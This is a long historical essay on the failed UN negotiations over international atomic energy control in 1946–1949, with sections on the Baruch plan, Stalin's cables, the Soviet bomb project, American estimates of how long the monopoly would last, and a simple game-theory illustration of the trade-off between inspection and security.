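With the diplomats stuck, the UNAEC put off the political argument and asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. Scientists from the member countries, including the Soviet Union, studied the question over the summer and sent their answer to the main negotiating committee on October 2. They wrote that they did not find "any basis in the available scientific facts" for supposing that effective control was technologically impossible.

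The double negative was deliberate, because the scientists had looked only at what the technology required and had refused to consider whether governments would accept it. They traced the steps from the mine to the bomb, identified the points where material could be diverted, and confirmed that peaceful and military work shared most of those steps. They did not recommend particular safeguards. Most of their information came from the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal report, so the Soviet member described the conclusions as "hypothetical and conditional".

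The Los Alamos association had claimed a year earlier that control was scientifically feasible, and the committee now supported that claim, with the agreement of scientists from both sides of the dispute. This was the most the movement's method ever achieved at the United Nations. Oppenheimer's board had hoped that people who studied the same facts would agree on a plan, but the committee could agree on the facts only because it left the choice of plan to others. The diplomats went back to disagreeing about inspection, ownership and the veto. The Americans and their allies still treated the finding as support for their side, and later accused the Soviet Union of ignoring technical knowledge.

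### Wallace's letter

In September the American government's disagreements became public. Wallace had written to Truman on July 23, criticizing the overall direction of policy toward the Soviet Union. According to Truman's diary, published by the Truman Library (1946), the president had asked every cabinet member for a memorandum, and only Wallace sent a real one. Truman passed it to Byrnes. When the letter seemed likely to leak, Wallace's department published it, as Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reported on September 18.

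Wallace urged Truman to seek a treaty even though the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had their own bombs. He called the veto question irrelevant and mainly criticized the American plan's stages. As he described them, other countries would have to stop their military research and disclose their uranium while the United States waited to decide whether they had behaved well enough to deserve its knowledge. He doubted that Americans would accept such an offer if the Soviet Union had the monopoly.

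Baruch was furious, and on one point he was right. Wallace had written as though the United States alone would decide when to move from one stage to the next, but Baruch had said in June that the charter should fix the stages or set out how to pass between them. Once the treaty was in force, the United States would have had no formal right to change its mind. Still, the American delegation had never proposed a schedule. A Soviet official could know that the treaty would contain one, but not whether the United States would take two years or twenty to give up its bombs.

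Baruch and Wallace met to settle the matter and failed. On October 2, the Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* carried Baruch's claim that Wallace had admitted his errors in private but would not sign a statement correcting them. Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse, according to an editor's note to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. By then Wallace had left the government, because Truman had demanded his resignation on September 20 in a wider quarrel over how to deal with the Soviet Union. After that, nobody in the cabinet openly argued for a softer plan.

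### From Molotov's speech to the December vote

In a speech to the General Assembly on October 29, Molotov charged that the Baruch plan was an attempt to protect the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might one day answer atomic bombs with their own. He proposed that all countries reduce their armaments, starting with a ban on making and using atomic energy for war. This made Gromyko's treaty part of a popular call for general disarmament.

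American officials decided to attack his sincerity. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) records that on November 8 Hancock and Acheson agreed on a reply. They would argue that the United States had negotiated for nearly a year, without success, about the weapon in which the Soviets were weakest, so it was unthinkable that the Soviets meant to disarm where they were strong. But the UNAEC had been meeting for less than five months, and the argument assumed that refusing the American plan was the same as refusing to disarm.

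The officials then discussed the UNAEC's upcoming report to the Security Council. Hancock and Franklin Lindsay, of the American delegation, suggested one that every member could accept. It would set out what everyone agreed on, then the principles of the United States and its friends, and then the position of the Soviet Union and Poland. That way, the Soviets would not have to take a public stand against the plan and might find it easier to change their minds later. Acheson thought the report should be interim, not final.

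On November 13 the UNAEC decided to report by the end of the year. On December 5 Baruch submitted his own text, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). Baruch wanted the members to approve the American principles, including the one on the veto, rather than just record them beside the Soviet ones. The members approved them on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

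This vote took place in the UNAEC, though some summaries place it in the Security Council. Nuremberg.Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), for example, says the plan failed there in December 1946 because of Soviet objections. Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative* (1947) congratulated Baruch on winning "acceptance by the Commission" and gave the same count of ten to nothing with two abstentions. The UNAEC dated its report December 31, 1946, and sent it to the Security Council that day, one day after the vote.

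The difference matters because no country had a veto in the UNAEC. It had the same members as the Security Council, plus Canada, but it could only make recommendations. The majority could outvote the Soviet Union there without binding it to anything, and the Soviet Union could abstain and still use its veto later in the Council. Baruch had won a vote, but he was no closer to an agreement with the Soviet Union, whose consent he needed.

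Baruch resigned at once, arguing that the matter now belonged to the Security Council, where Senator Warren Austin represented the United States. Truman accepted the resignation on January 4. A General Assembly resolution of December 14 had also given the Council responsibility for general disarmament.

The report kept most of the consultants' plan but softened it in one respect. International ownership of mines and of ore in the ground was "not to be regarded as mandatory". Inspectors would have unimpeded access to the territory of every country that joined. A single treaty would contain the whole program, with a schedule of stages, and the UNAEC would decide when each stage was complete. The members still did not say how long any stage would last.

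### The talks of 1947 and 1948

The Security Council debated the report early in 1947, failed to agree, and returned the problem to the UNAEC in March. Some designers of the American plan, including Oppenheimer, now thought the United States should withdraw from the talks. The allies disagreed, and the negotiations continued mainly because no government wanted to be blamed for ending them.

The Soviet delegation had by then proposed twelve amendments to the first report. One of them would have let the control bodies take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". This was at least worth exploring, because it separated the daily work of control, which a veto would have crippled, from the punishment of violators. Baruch had resigned before the Soviet Union offered the amendment, so his successors, who had inherited his position, are to blame for missing this chance. Wu, following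 Bechhoefer, instead blames Baruch for accepting nothing less than his original proposal.

Another amendment called for the destruction of all atomic weapons, finished or unfinished. The American delegate pointed out that taking a bomb apart leaves the fissile material, which is the hard part to make, and that the main question was who would control that material. The Soviet delegate agreed that nobody should destroy the material, but would not discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons. The delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

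On June 11, 1947, Gromyko finally presented a Soviet plan for international control. An international commission would periodically inspect declared mines and plants, check their accounts, and recommend action to governments and the Security Council. It could also conduct special investigations if it suspected a violation. Nations would own and run everything themselves. The Soviet Union still wanted a separate treaty banning atomic weapons first.

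This was a considerable advance on the previous June, when Gromyko had offered only a committee to study control. It also closely resembled the system of national plants and visiting inspectors that Lilienthal's board had studied and rejected, and the majority of the UNAEC rejected it for similar reasons. Inspectors who came at intervals could miss what happened between visits, and the Soviet Union refused to let them live permanently in the countries they inspected. American officials thought the scheme was mostly bookkeeping. The majority also complained that it virtually ignored undeclared plants. This complaint was somewhat unfair, since the proposal provided for special investigations, but Gromyko did not explain how inspectors would come to suspect a plant they had no right to look for.

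The majority, meanwhile, was working out the details of its own plan. Its second report, of September 11, 1947, moved back toward the consultants' position on ownership. The international agency would own uranium and thorium once miners had extracted them, along with nuclear fuel and the dangerous plants, but as a trustee for all the countries that signed. The treaty, not the agency, would set how much material and how many plants each region could have. The members also drew up 21 proposals on inspection. Inspectors looking for hidden plants would sometimes need a court warrant or special consent.

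These details answered some reasonable fears about an agency with unlimited powers, but the Soviet Union objected to having such an agency at all. Gromyko had called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in the internal life of states. This time the Soviet Union voted against the report, and only Poland abstained. The same month a Soviet speaker, in a speech printed as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, told the General Assembly that eighteen months of work had completed none of the tasks the Assembly had set in January 1946. The majority could hardly deny this, but it blamed the Soviet government.

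On April 5, 1948, the UNAEC formally rejected the Soviet proposals of the previous June. In its third report, adopted on May 17, the commission said the talks had reached an impasse and asked to suspend them. Its members thought it useless to work out the stages or anything else in more detail until the great powers agreed on the basic principles. They admitted that they were asking nations to give up a great deal of sovereignty but saw no alternative. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved all three of the commission's reports. Most accounts of a Soviet veto of the Baruch plan in 1946 probably refer to this later vote.

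By then the governments concerned no longer thought that a better atomic plan would help. In August the Department of State agreed with the British, in *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire* (1948), that the underlying problem was Soviet conduct toward the rest of the world. In November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, and told the UNAEC to keep trying. The delegates met for another year, repeated their positions, and suspended their work in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

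## Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Stalin would almost certainly have refused any plan that kept the Soviet Union from building its own atomic bomb. He had made the bomb his government's highest priority ten months before Baruch spoke at the United Nations, and the work went on throughout the talks. It is harder to say whether he would have refused a smaller agreement, because nobody offered him one. In private cables in late 1946 he accepted permanent inspection of atomic energy in principle, but he and his foreign minister left open what the inspectors would be allowed to see.

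### The Soviet bomb project

The Soviet project began in September 1942, when Stalin signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. A spy in London had already sent Moscow the MAUD report, a British government study that concluded a bomb was possible. But Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick, and the German army was deep inside the country, so the physicist Igor Kurchatov had few people and very little uranium. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian estimates that the project had about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

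After Hiroshima the Soviet project grew very quickly. On August 20, 1945, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee under Beria to build the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. On January 25, 1946, one day after the General Assembly created the UNAEC, Stalin met Kurchatov at the Kremlin. According to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946), Stalin told him to work "broadly, on a Russian scale" and talked of giving scientists cars and country houses. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some capacity, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

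Espionage sped up the Soviet project. Klaus Fuchs told Moscow that plutonium fissions spontaneously, a problem Soviet physicists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium to test. He also described the Nagasaki bomb in detail, and Kurchatov's team used its design for the first Soviet bomb. Holloway thinks they could have built one without this help, though more slowly. In an unpublished 1941 paper, two Soviet physicists had already calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of fissile material. This supports the American scientists' claim that there was no single secret to keep.

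But spies could not supply uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Its scientists had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 the Soviet authorities found large deposits in the mountains of their occupation zone in Germany. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started on December 25, 1946, five days before the UNAEC approved Baruch's principles. His first reactor for making plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948.

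The timing made the American plan especially unattractive to Moscow. The early survey of uranium deposits would have exposed the weakest part of the Soviet program. Kurchatov had set 1947 as the target for the first Soviet bomb. If Stalin believed him, he expected to have his own weapon in a year or so and had little reason to make large concessions for an agreement.

### The cables of late 1946

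Historians long had to infer Stalin's view of the negotiations from speeches and memoirs. In 2020 the historian Sergey Radchenko published eleven documents from Stalin's personal papers, ten of them from the last three months of 1946. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway's Wilson Center commentary on them, also describes a letter that helps explain the documents.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation at the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and Beria on October 12. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and urged it to be more active. He thought the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. Sixteen days later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes that the two were connected.

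Even so, the disarmament proposal that Molotov took to the General Assembly on October 29 did not mention international control, and the Americans attacked it for the omission. Molotov gave this criticism as his reason when he asked Stalin, code-named "Druzhkov," to approve an additional point on November 7 in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (Molotov, 1946). The point called for permanent international control within the system of the Security Council, with "special inspection bodies" to enforce both arms reductions and a ban on the military use of atomic energy. Molotov added that if the Assembly adopted it, the Soviet Union would have to come up with more specific proposals.

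Stalin agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (Stalin, 1946), but wanted to separate control of atomic energy from control of other forces. He would accept indefinite inspection of atomic energy, but thought that once countries had reduced their other forces, further control was "not to our advantage". He also suggested adopting the Americans' proposal on inspection, so that Molotov could present the whole package as a "Russian-American proposal". He left the choice to Molotov.

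Molotov then drafted a text with two commissions, a temporary one for conventional arms and a permanent one for atomic energy. On November 25, in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (Molotov, 1946), he proposed leaving out the words that showed the conventional arms commission was temporary, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticize and he could raise the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin agreed to this as well.

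Much of this was about appearances, but it was probably more than propaganda, since Stalin had no need to mislead Molotov. He was also more willing to accept permanent inspectors for atomic energy than for his army. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, a ban with permanent inspectors would initially have required it to give up much more than the Soviet Union. Stalin had accepted inspection in principle but could still limit it, because any control body would have worked within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

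Molotov's more specific proposals probably became the control plan that Gromyko presented in June 1947. If so, the American criticism and Skobeltsyn's letter had some effect on Soviet policy but did not bring the two sides close to agreement.

In December Stalin was still giving tactical advice. Molotov wanted to amend an American draft resolution on disarmament by adding a deadline for governments to submit information about their armed forces. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (Stalin, 1946), Stalin warned that the deadline's purpose was too transparent and that it was not worth "granting the partners an easy victory". He accepted the rest of the American draft as a basis, and the General Assembly's political committee unanimously adopted a resolution that included most of Molotov's wording.

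In these exchanges about inspection, neither man mentioned the Soviet bomb project or asked what inspectors would find there. They may have thought the subject too secret even for enciphered cables, or they may have seen no need to discuss it because neither expected inspectors ever to arrive.

### The case that refusal was certain

When Holloway began writing *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he shared Bohr's hope that an early approach could have led to cooperation. He had given up that hope by the time he finished, and he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam, because doing so might have left less bitterness between the two countries.

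Part of his argument is that Stalin did not expect an American attack in the near future. Stalin worried more that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, and he thought that showing fear would encourage this. In a 1946 interview he said that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He also expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and wanted to be ready for it. The shared fear of atomic war that the scientists were counting on was therefore unlikely to move him.

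According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin suspected that international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and would have rejected the Baruch plan even without its demand about the veto.

Craig and Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). They found that in late 1945 Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate former foreign minister, and made concessions on international control. But in *The Nuclear Age*, a review of their book, Bischof (2010) explains that they think Stalin was only feigning cooperation, since he could veto any plan that reached the Security Council. This would explain why Soviet diplomats readily agreed to the UNAEC that December but insisted that it answer to the Council.

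The two authors also argue that the bomb itself made a partial agreement useless. *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), another review, in Times Higher Education, says they think neither government could accept even a one percent chance that the other was cheating. The reviewer points out that countries have since built arms control systems that once seemed impossible, which is a reasonable objection to treating one percent as a permanent rule. But some risk of cheating was easier to tolerate when both sides had thousands of weapons than in 1946, when a few hidden bombs could have given one country a monopoly.

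Gromyko, who had negotiated for the Soviet Union, agreed in retrospect. Holloway's commentary quotes him as saying about forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko knew Stalin and had less reason by then to defend the official line. But he was speaking from memory, and his son published the remark in 2009. In an essay in the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (Holloway and Burr, 1994), Holloway had warned readers to treat Gromyko's memoirs with caution. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had thought Truman would give them up.

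The crash program is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a government can prepare for talks to fail while still hoping they succeed. The United States also kept making bombs during the negotiations. Stalin's secrecy is stronger evidence. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the plutonium reactor, and The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway's finding that very few of the prisoners who worked in the mines were freed even after completing their sentences. Foreign inspectors or managers with free access to these sites would have seen far more than the uranium accounts. Bischof notes that Moscow also resisted inspection later in the Cold War, when it had a large arsenal and no longer needed to catch up.

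### The case that it was not certain

The opposing argument is that nobody made an offer that a country without the bomb could have accepted. A government willing to accept equal terms might still refuse Baruch's open-ended stages because they were unfair.

There was also almost no attempt to find out what Stalin might accept. Holloway was struck that Washington and Moscow never discussed the substance of international control at any point between Hiroshima and June 1946. Their only real contact on the subject was the December 1945 meeting to arrange the UN commission. In November 1946 the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to see Stalin so that he could report Stalin's views on atomic control to Truman. According to a cable from Dekanozov, the deputy foreign minister, Smith said that Truman considered the question very important. Dekanozov replied that Stalin was on vacation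 and asked when Smith would like to be received. By then the UNAEC had less than six weeks to finish its report.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former scientific adviser to the French delegation, thought the majority later missed a real opportunity. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), he argued that the Soviet proposal of June 1947 closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection of their own plants. He thought that if every country had accepted such a treaty in the 1940s, it could have greatly slowed or even prevented the arms race.

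The systems of inspection were similar, but the bargains were very different. The 1968 treaty lets five countries, including the Soviet Union (now Russia), keep their nuclear weapons. In 1947 the same terms would have left the United States as the only nuclear power, which Stalin was trying to prevent. The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban on all atomic weapons first. Goldschmidt's comparison shows that governments could later accept inspection of nationally owned plants, which the majority had rejected as inadequate, but not that Stalin would have accepted the rest of the treaty.

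According to a New Zealand government report in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet diplomats complained that the Americans had insisted on inspection until Moscow offered it, then decided that inspection was not enough without international ownership. The complaint was mostly unfair, since Lilienthal's board had reached that conclusion in March 1946, before any Soviet offer. But Baruch's team had wanted to rely more on inspection than the board did, so Soviet officials had some reason to be confused about what the Americans considered essential.

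To test Stalin's intentions, an offer would have needed an early date for dismantling the American bombs, and probably a direct approach like the one Stimson suggested in September 1945. Stalin would have found even Stimson's terms hard to accept, because both countries would have stopped work when only the United States knew from experience how to build a bomb. He would probably have refused a better offer too, or accepted it and continued work in secret. But an offer that asked both sides to give up something at the same time would have revealed more about his intentions than the Baruch plan did.

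### Which documents are missing?

The published cables cover only part of the negotiations. They begin more than four months after Baruch's speech, so they omit Stalin's first reaction and his instructions for Gromyko's reply. Gromyko sent Moscow the text of Baruch's final terms on December 16, but the collection contains neither an answer nor an order to abstain in the vote two weeks later. Its only document on the later talks is a draft directive of November 1948, which required a ban on atomic weapons before any discussion of quotas for atomic production.

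Holloway wrote in 1994 that Stalin made nuclear decisions with very few people and that the most important archive, the Presidential Archive, was still closed to foreign researchers. Russia has since released extensive records of the bomb project, but there are fewer good sources on how the project affected Soviet diplomacy.

The most useful discovery would be a record of how Beria's committee or the Foreign Ministry prepared the inspection plan of June 1947. If officials worked out which plants to declare and what inspectors could see there, that would suggest they thought the plan might take effect. Plans to hide the plutonium works would be evidence against this. But Stalin may have settled such questions in conversation and left no record of his reasons.

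### Could Soviet scientists have formed a movement?

Soviet scientists could not have formed anything like the Federation. They had no independent associations like the ones at Chicago and Los Alamos, no free press and no legislature to lobby. According to Holloway, some managed to stay out of the bomb project, and Andrei Sakharov, who later helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, at first turned down invitations to join. But explaining such a refusal in public would have been dangerous.

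The best-known quarrel, between the famous physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and Beria, shows how little freedom Soviet scientists had to object. Kapitsa, a member of the special committee, wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. He complained about how Beria ran the project but did not ask Stalin to stop it. He left the committee, and his son told PBS that he also lost his institute after the quarrel. Even loyal scientists were under suspicion. According to Kurchatov, someone at the January 1946 meeting with Stalin questioned whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the country.

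Many Soviet scientists also did not want to stop the work. They felt that the main responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the bomb first. Sakharov later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought their work necessary to create a balance in the world. The bomb also protected them from ideological attack. After the war, Marxist philosophers tried to renew their 1930s campaign against modern physics, but the government stopped them because it needed the physicists. Holloway describes the physicists as the closest thing to civil society under Stalin, but their limited freedom depended on their usefulness to the bomb project.

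They also had little contact with foreign colleagues. Very few Soviet scientists could travel abroad between the mid-1930s and the mid-1950s, according to The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence sent one of them, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, to Copenhagen in November 1945 to question Bohr about the bomb. Holloway finds that Bohr told him only what the Smyth Report had already made public.

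Soviet scientists could still give advice in private, as Skobeltsyn did. Another Soviet representative, Dr. Alexandrov, signed the UNAEC's technical report, which encouraged some people abroad. The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) described his signature as the first sign that Moscow might be softening its position. But both men belonged to an official delegation, and neither could appeal to the public if the government ignored him.

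In March 1954, a year after Stalin's death, Kurchatov and several other leading scientists wrote to the Soviet leadership that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. Their warning was the closest Soviet counterpart to the early American ones. Like the Franck Report, it was confidential and came from people who had worked on the bomb, but by then both countries had tested thermonuclear weapons.

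## Did the United States want an agreement, and could any plan have been safe for both sides?

Truman and Baruch would have accepted international control, but only if the United States kept the bomb until they were sure nobody else could build one. They also thought they had plenty of time, because Groves was telling the government that the monopoly would probably last twenty years. But even two governments that both wanted an agreement might not have found one that was safe for both, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet atomic plants.

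### Groves's twenty years

Groves's estimates of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb grew longer during the autumn of 1945. The historian Michael Gordin identifies three in *How Long Until Armageddon?* In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need five to twenty. In November, he told the Senate that a country working in complete secrecy would need fifteen to twenty, "more likely the latter".

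Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might take six years to build a bomb. In *One World or None*, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, counting from 1946. Both estimates were slightly too long, since the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Some of the scientists closest to the government were further off. Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this was a bad guess.

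Gordin points out that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves's main secret was uranium. He ran the Combined Development Trust, the American and British body buying up the world's ore. On December 3, 1945, Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the countries in the Trust's group controlled 97 percent of current uranium output. He wanted the figures kept secret even from American citizens, so hardly anyone who heard his twenty-year estimate could examine his reasoning.

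Groves was more cautious in the letter than in his testimony. He conceded that controlling all the world's uranium was impossible. His group held only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that might be usable in ten years or more, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. He doubted that the Soviets could use their ore unless "costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin did disregard them. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and the Soviets had already found roughly that much uranium oxide in Germany.

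Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project most, and that Groves erred by judging the Soviet economy by what it could do under normal circumstances. The physicists' estimates were closer partly by luck, because they thought of the bomb mainly as a problem in physics, which was the easier part, and gave less weight to the industrial problems that took up most of the four years.

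Truman believed the long estimate, and a president who expected to be ahead for twenty years had little reason to take risks for an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe trace his confidence in a lasting monopoly directly to Groves, and according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. Others in the cabinet agreed. In a letter catalogued as *Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Secretary of Agriculture Clinton Anderson doubted that Russia could build a bomb and credited Americans with a unique genius for technology.

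The American government was secretly cornering the uranium supply while proposing that an international body own it. These ore purchases are better evidence that American officials thought they had an alternative to an agreement than that they were acting in bad faith. The purchases began during the war, and a government unsure whether talks would succeed had good reason to continue them.

### Seven bombs

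The United States also kept making bombs during the talks. According to Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security*, Groves advised the Senate's atomic energy committee to continue production until there was a workable international policy, at an estimated cost of $500 million a year. He told the same committee that inspectors would have to be able to go "into every man's house". In January 1946 he gave Congress a choice between an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies.

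The United States was far from the supremacy its planners imagined. That same month, the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan to attack seventeen Soviet cities with 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of the year the country had about seven, by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, and none of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load the bombs onto aircraft. Groves guarded the stockpile figures so closely that the staff officers who wrote war plans did not know them. Even Truman had no clear idea of the number in 1946, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the following year.

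This makes it hard to argue that the American government was using the talks as cover for a rapid build-up. But the small stockpile was not a gesture of restraint either, since Washington never presented it to Moscow as one. The Americans also had a reason to hide its size. They were counting on the bomb to make up for the army they were sending home, and an inspector would have discovered that they had only seven bombs to back up the threat.

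### How much did Truman and Baruch want a deal?

Truman was interested enough in international control to have a plan drawn up and sent to the United Nations, but he was strict about its conditions from the start. In December 1945 Byrnes omitted key passages about stages from the proposal he took to Moscow, and Truman made him put them back. In *Letter from Harry S. Truman to James Byrnes (1946)*, Truman complained that he had been "completely in the dark" about the conference and called Romania and Bulgaria police states. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, Truman had lost interest in an agreement and decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy.

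Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian quoted by Summerscales, says that Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the American bombs. Summerscales says more mildly that Truman would not give them up without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Stimson's last memorandum shows that an American official could be willing to ask for less. But no inspection system could have given the guarantee Truman wanted in 1946, so in practice his condition came close to a refusal.

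Baruch wanted his plan to succeed but did not want to compromise. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he and his associates believed the plan offered as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the country to stay ahead for decades. Their position depended on a forecast like Groves's.

Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid*, argues that Baruch deliberately designed the plan as propaganda. American officials certainly wanted Moscow to take the blame if the talks failed, but it seems more likely that Baruch made his demand about the veto because he thought it was important. The demand gave the Soviets a respectable reason to reject the plan, which a propagandist would have wanted to avoid, and Baruch argued with Acheson and ignored the doubts of Eisenhower and Nimitz to keep it in.

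Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider the most detailed and reliable history, puts more weight on American leaders' mistaken beliefs that there was an atomic secret, that their monopoly would last a long time, and that the bomb would give them power over Soviet diplomacy. Barton Bernstein is more even-handed, concluding that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. If Herken is right, better information might have made the Americans more flexible. It would have helped much less if Bernstein is right, because some of the risks were real.

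Herken's account fits Truman and Baruch well, since their confidence rested on a forecast that was wrong by sixteen years and an arsenal that barely existed. But even with those mistakes corrected, both governments would still have needed a safe way to get from an American monopoly to international control.

### What each side would have risked

Henry Wallace compared this problem to a card game in his July 1946 letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic research had progressed or how much uranium and thorium the country had. He said the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game".

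The table follows the order of the American plan. The order of the early steps comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and the rule about when bomb production would stop comes from Baruch.

| Stage | Country | Still holds | Reveals | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | United States | Bombs, plants and most of the world's ore supply | Basic theory | The Soviet project continues during the talks |
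| | Soviet Union | A secret bomb project and a large army | Almost nothing | The American arsenal grows during the talks |
| Survey of raw materials | United States | Bombs and working plants | Its ore, and perhaps the Trust's secret purchases | Early disclosures help Soviet physicists |
| | Soviet Union | Its plants and army | Its uranium deposits, and much of its territory | The Americans learn what they want and leave |
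| Transfer of plants to the ADA | United States | Its existing bombs | How to build and run the plants | The Soviets learn the methods and leave, or keep a hidden plant |
| | Soviet Union | Its army | Its reactors and laboratories | It has stopped its own program while the Americans still have bombs |
| End of the American arsenal | United States | Its share of ADA plants | The size of the stockpile and the design of the bomb | A few hidden Soviet bombs would be the only ones in the world |
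| | Soviet Union | Its army and its share of ADA plants | Little that is new | The Americans have hidden some bombs |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have taken most of its risks early, and the United States would have taken most of its own late. Gromyko's proposal reversed this order by putting American disarmament before inspection.

Wallace exaggerated the American bargaining advantage. He counted the stockpile among the main American strengths, presumably without knowing that it held only a few bombs, and Soviet spies had already learned much of what the United States was keeping secret. He also underrated the Soviet position. American military planners had so little intelligence about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets there. Soviet secrecy was therefore protecting the country's plants from attack as well as giving Stalin something to bargain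 with.

The negotiators could have spread the risks more evenly by letting the stages overlap. The State Department's plan of December 1945, drawn up under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, would have allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The United States might, for example, have stopped making bombs on the day the surveyors entered the Soviet Union. This would have been fairer than Baruch's sequence, and the United States would have given up few bombs at the rate it was producing them, but it would not have changed what the surveyors could see.

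### The transparency–security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the need for inspection can prevent an agreement even when both sides would benefit from one. An agreement would spare them an expensive arms race, and enough inspection would remove the fear of cheating. But governments refuse, they argue, because inspectors checking for arms would also see other things, such as weak defenses or the exact location of a plant.

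In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, one state might arm, and another might respond by attacking it or building more weapons itself. An agreement needs a minimum level of inspection, so that the first state would probably be caught if it cheated. It also needs a maximum, so that the second state doesn't learn so much that it would do better by breaking the agreement and using what it knows. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The minimum rises if the first state could arm quickly, or if arming would greatly change the balance of power. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

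This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler calculation than theirs. Suppose keeping the treaty is worth 0 points to each side. The Soviet Union gains 60 points if it secretly builds a bomb and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. The United States gains 60 points if it destroys the Soviet plants in a surprise attack and loses 40 if the attack fails.

If the chance of catching a secret plant is *p*, the Soviet Union's average gain from cheating is 60(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 75 percent. If the chance that an attack succeeds is *q*, the average American gain from attacking is 60*q* − 40(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 40 percent. More inspection raises both chances.

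| Inspection (invented figures) | Chance of catching a secret plant | Soviet gain from cheating | Chance an attack succeeds | American gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional visits to declared plants | 30% | +36 | 15% | −25 |
| Inspectors living at declared plants | 55% | +16 | 35% | −5 |
| Travel elsewhere, with notice | 70% | +4 | 50% | +10 |
| Travel anywhere at any time | 90% | −12 | 75% | +35 |

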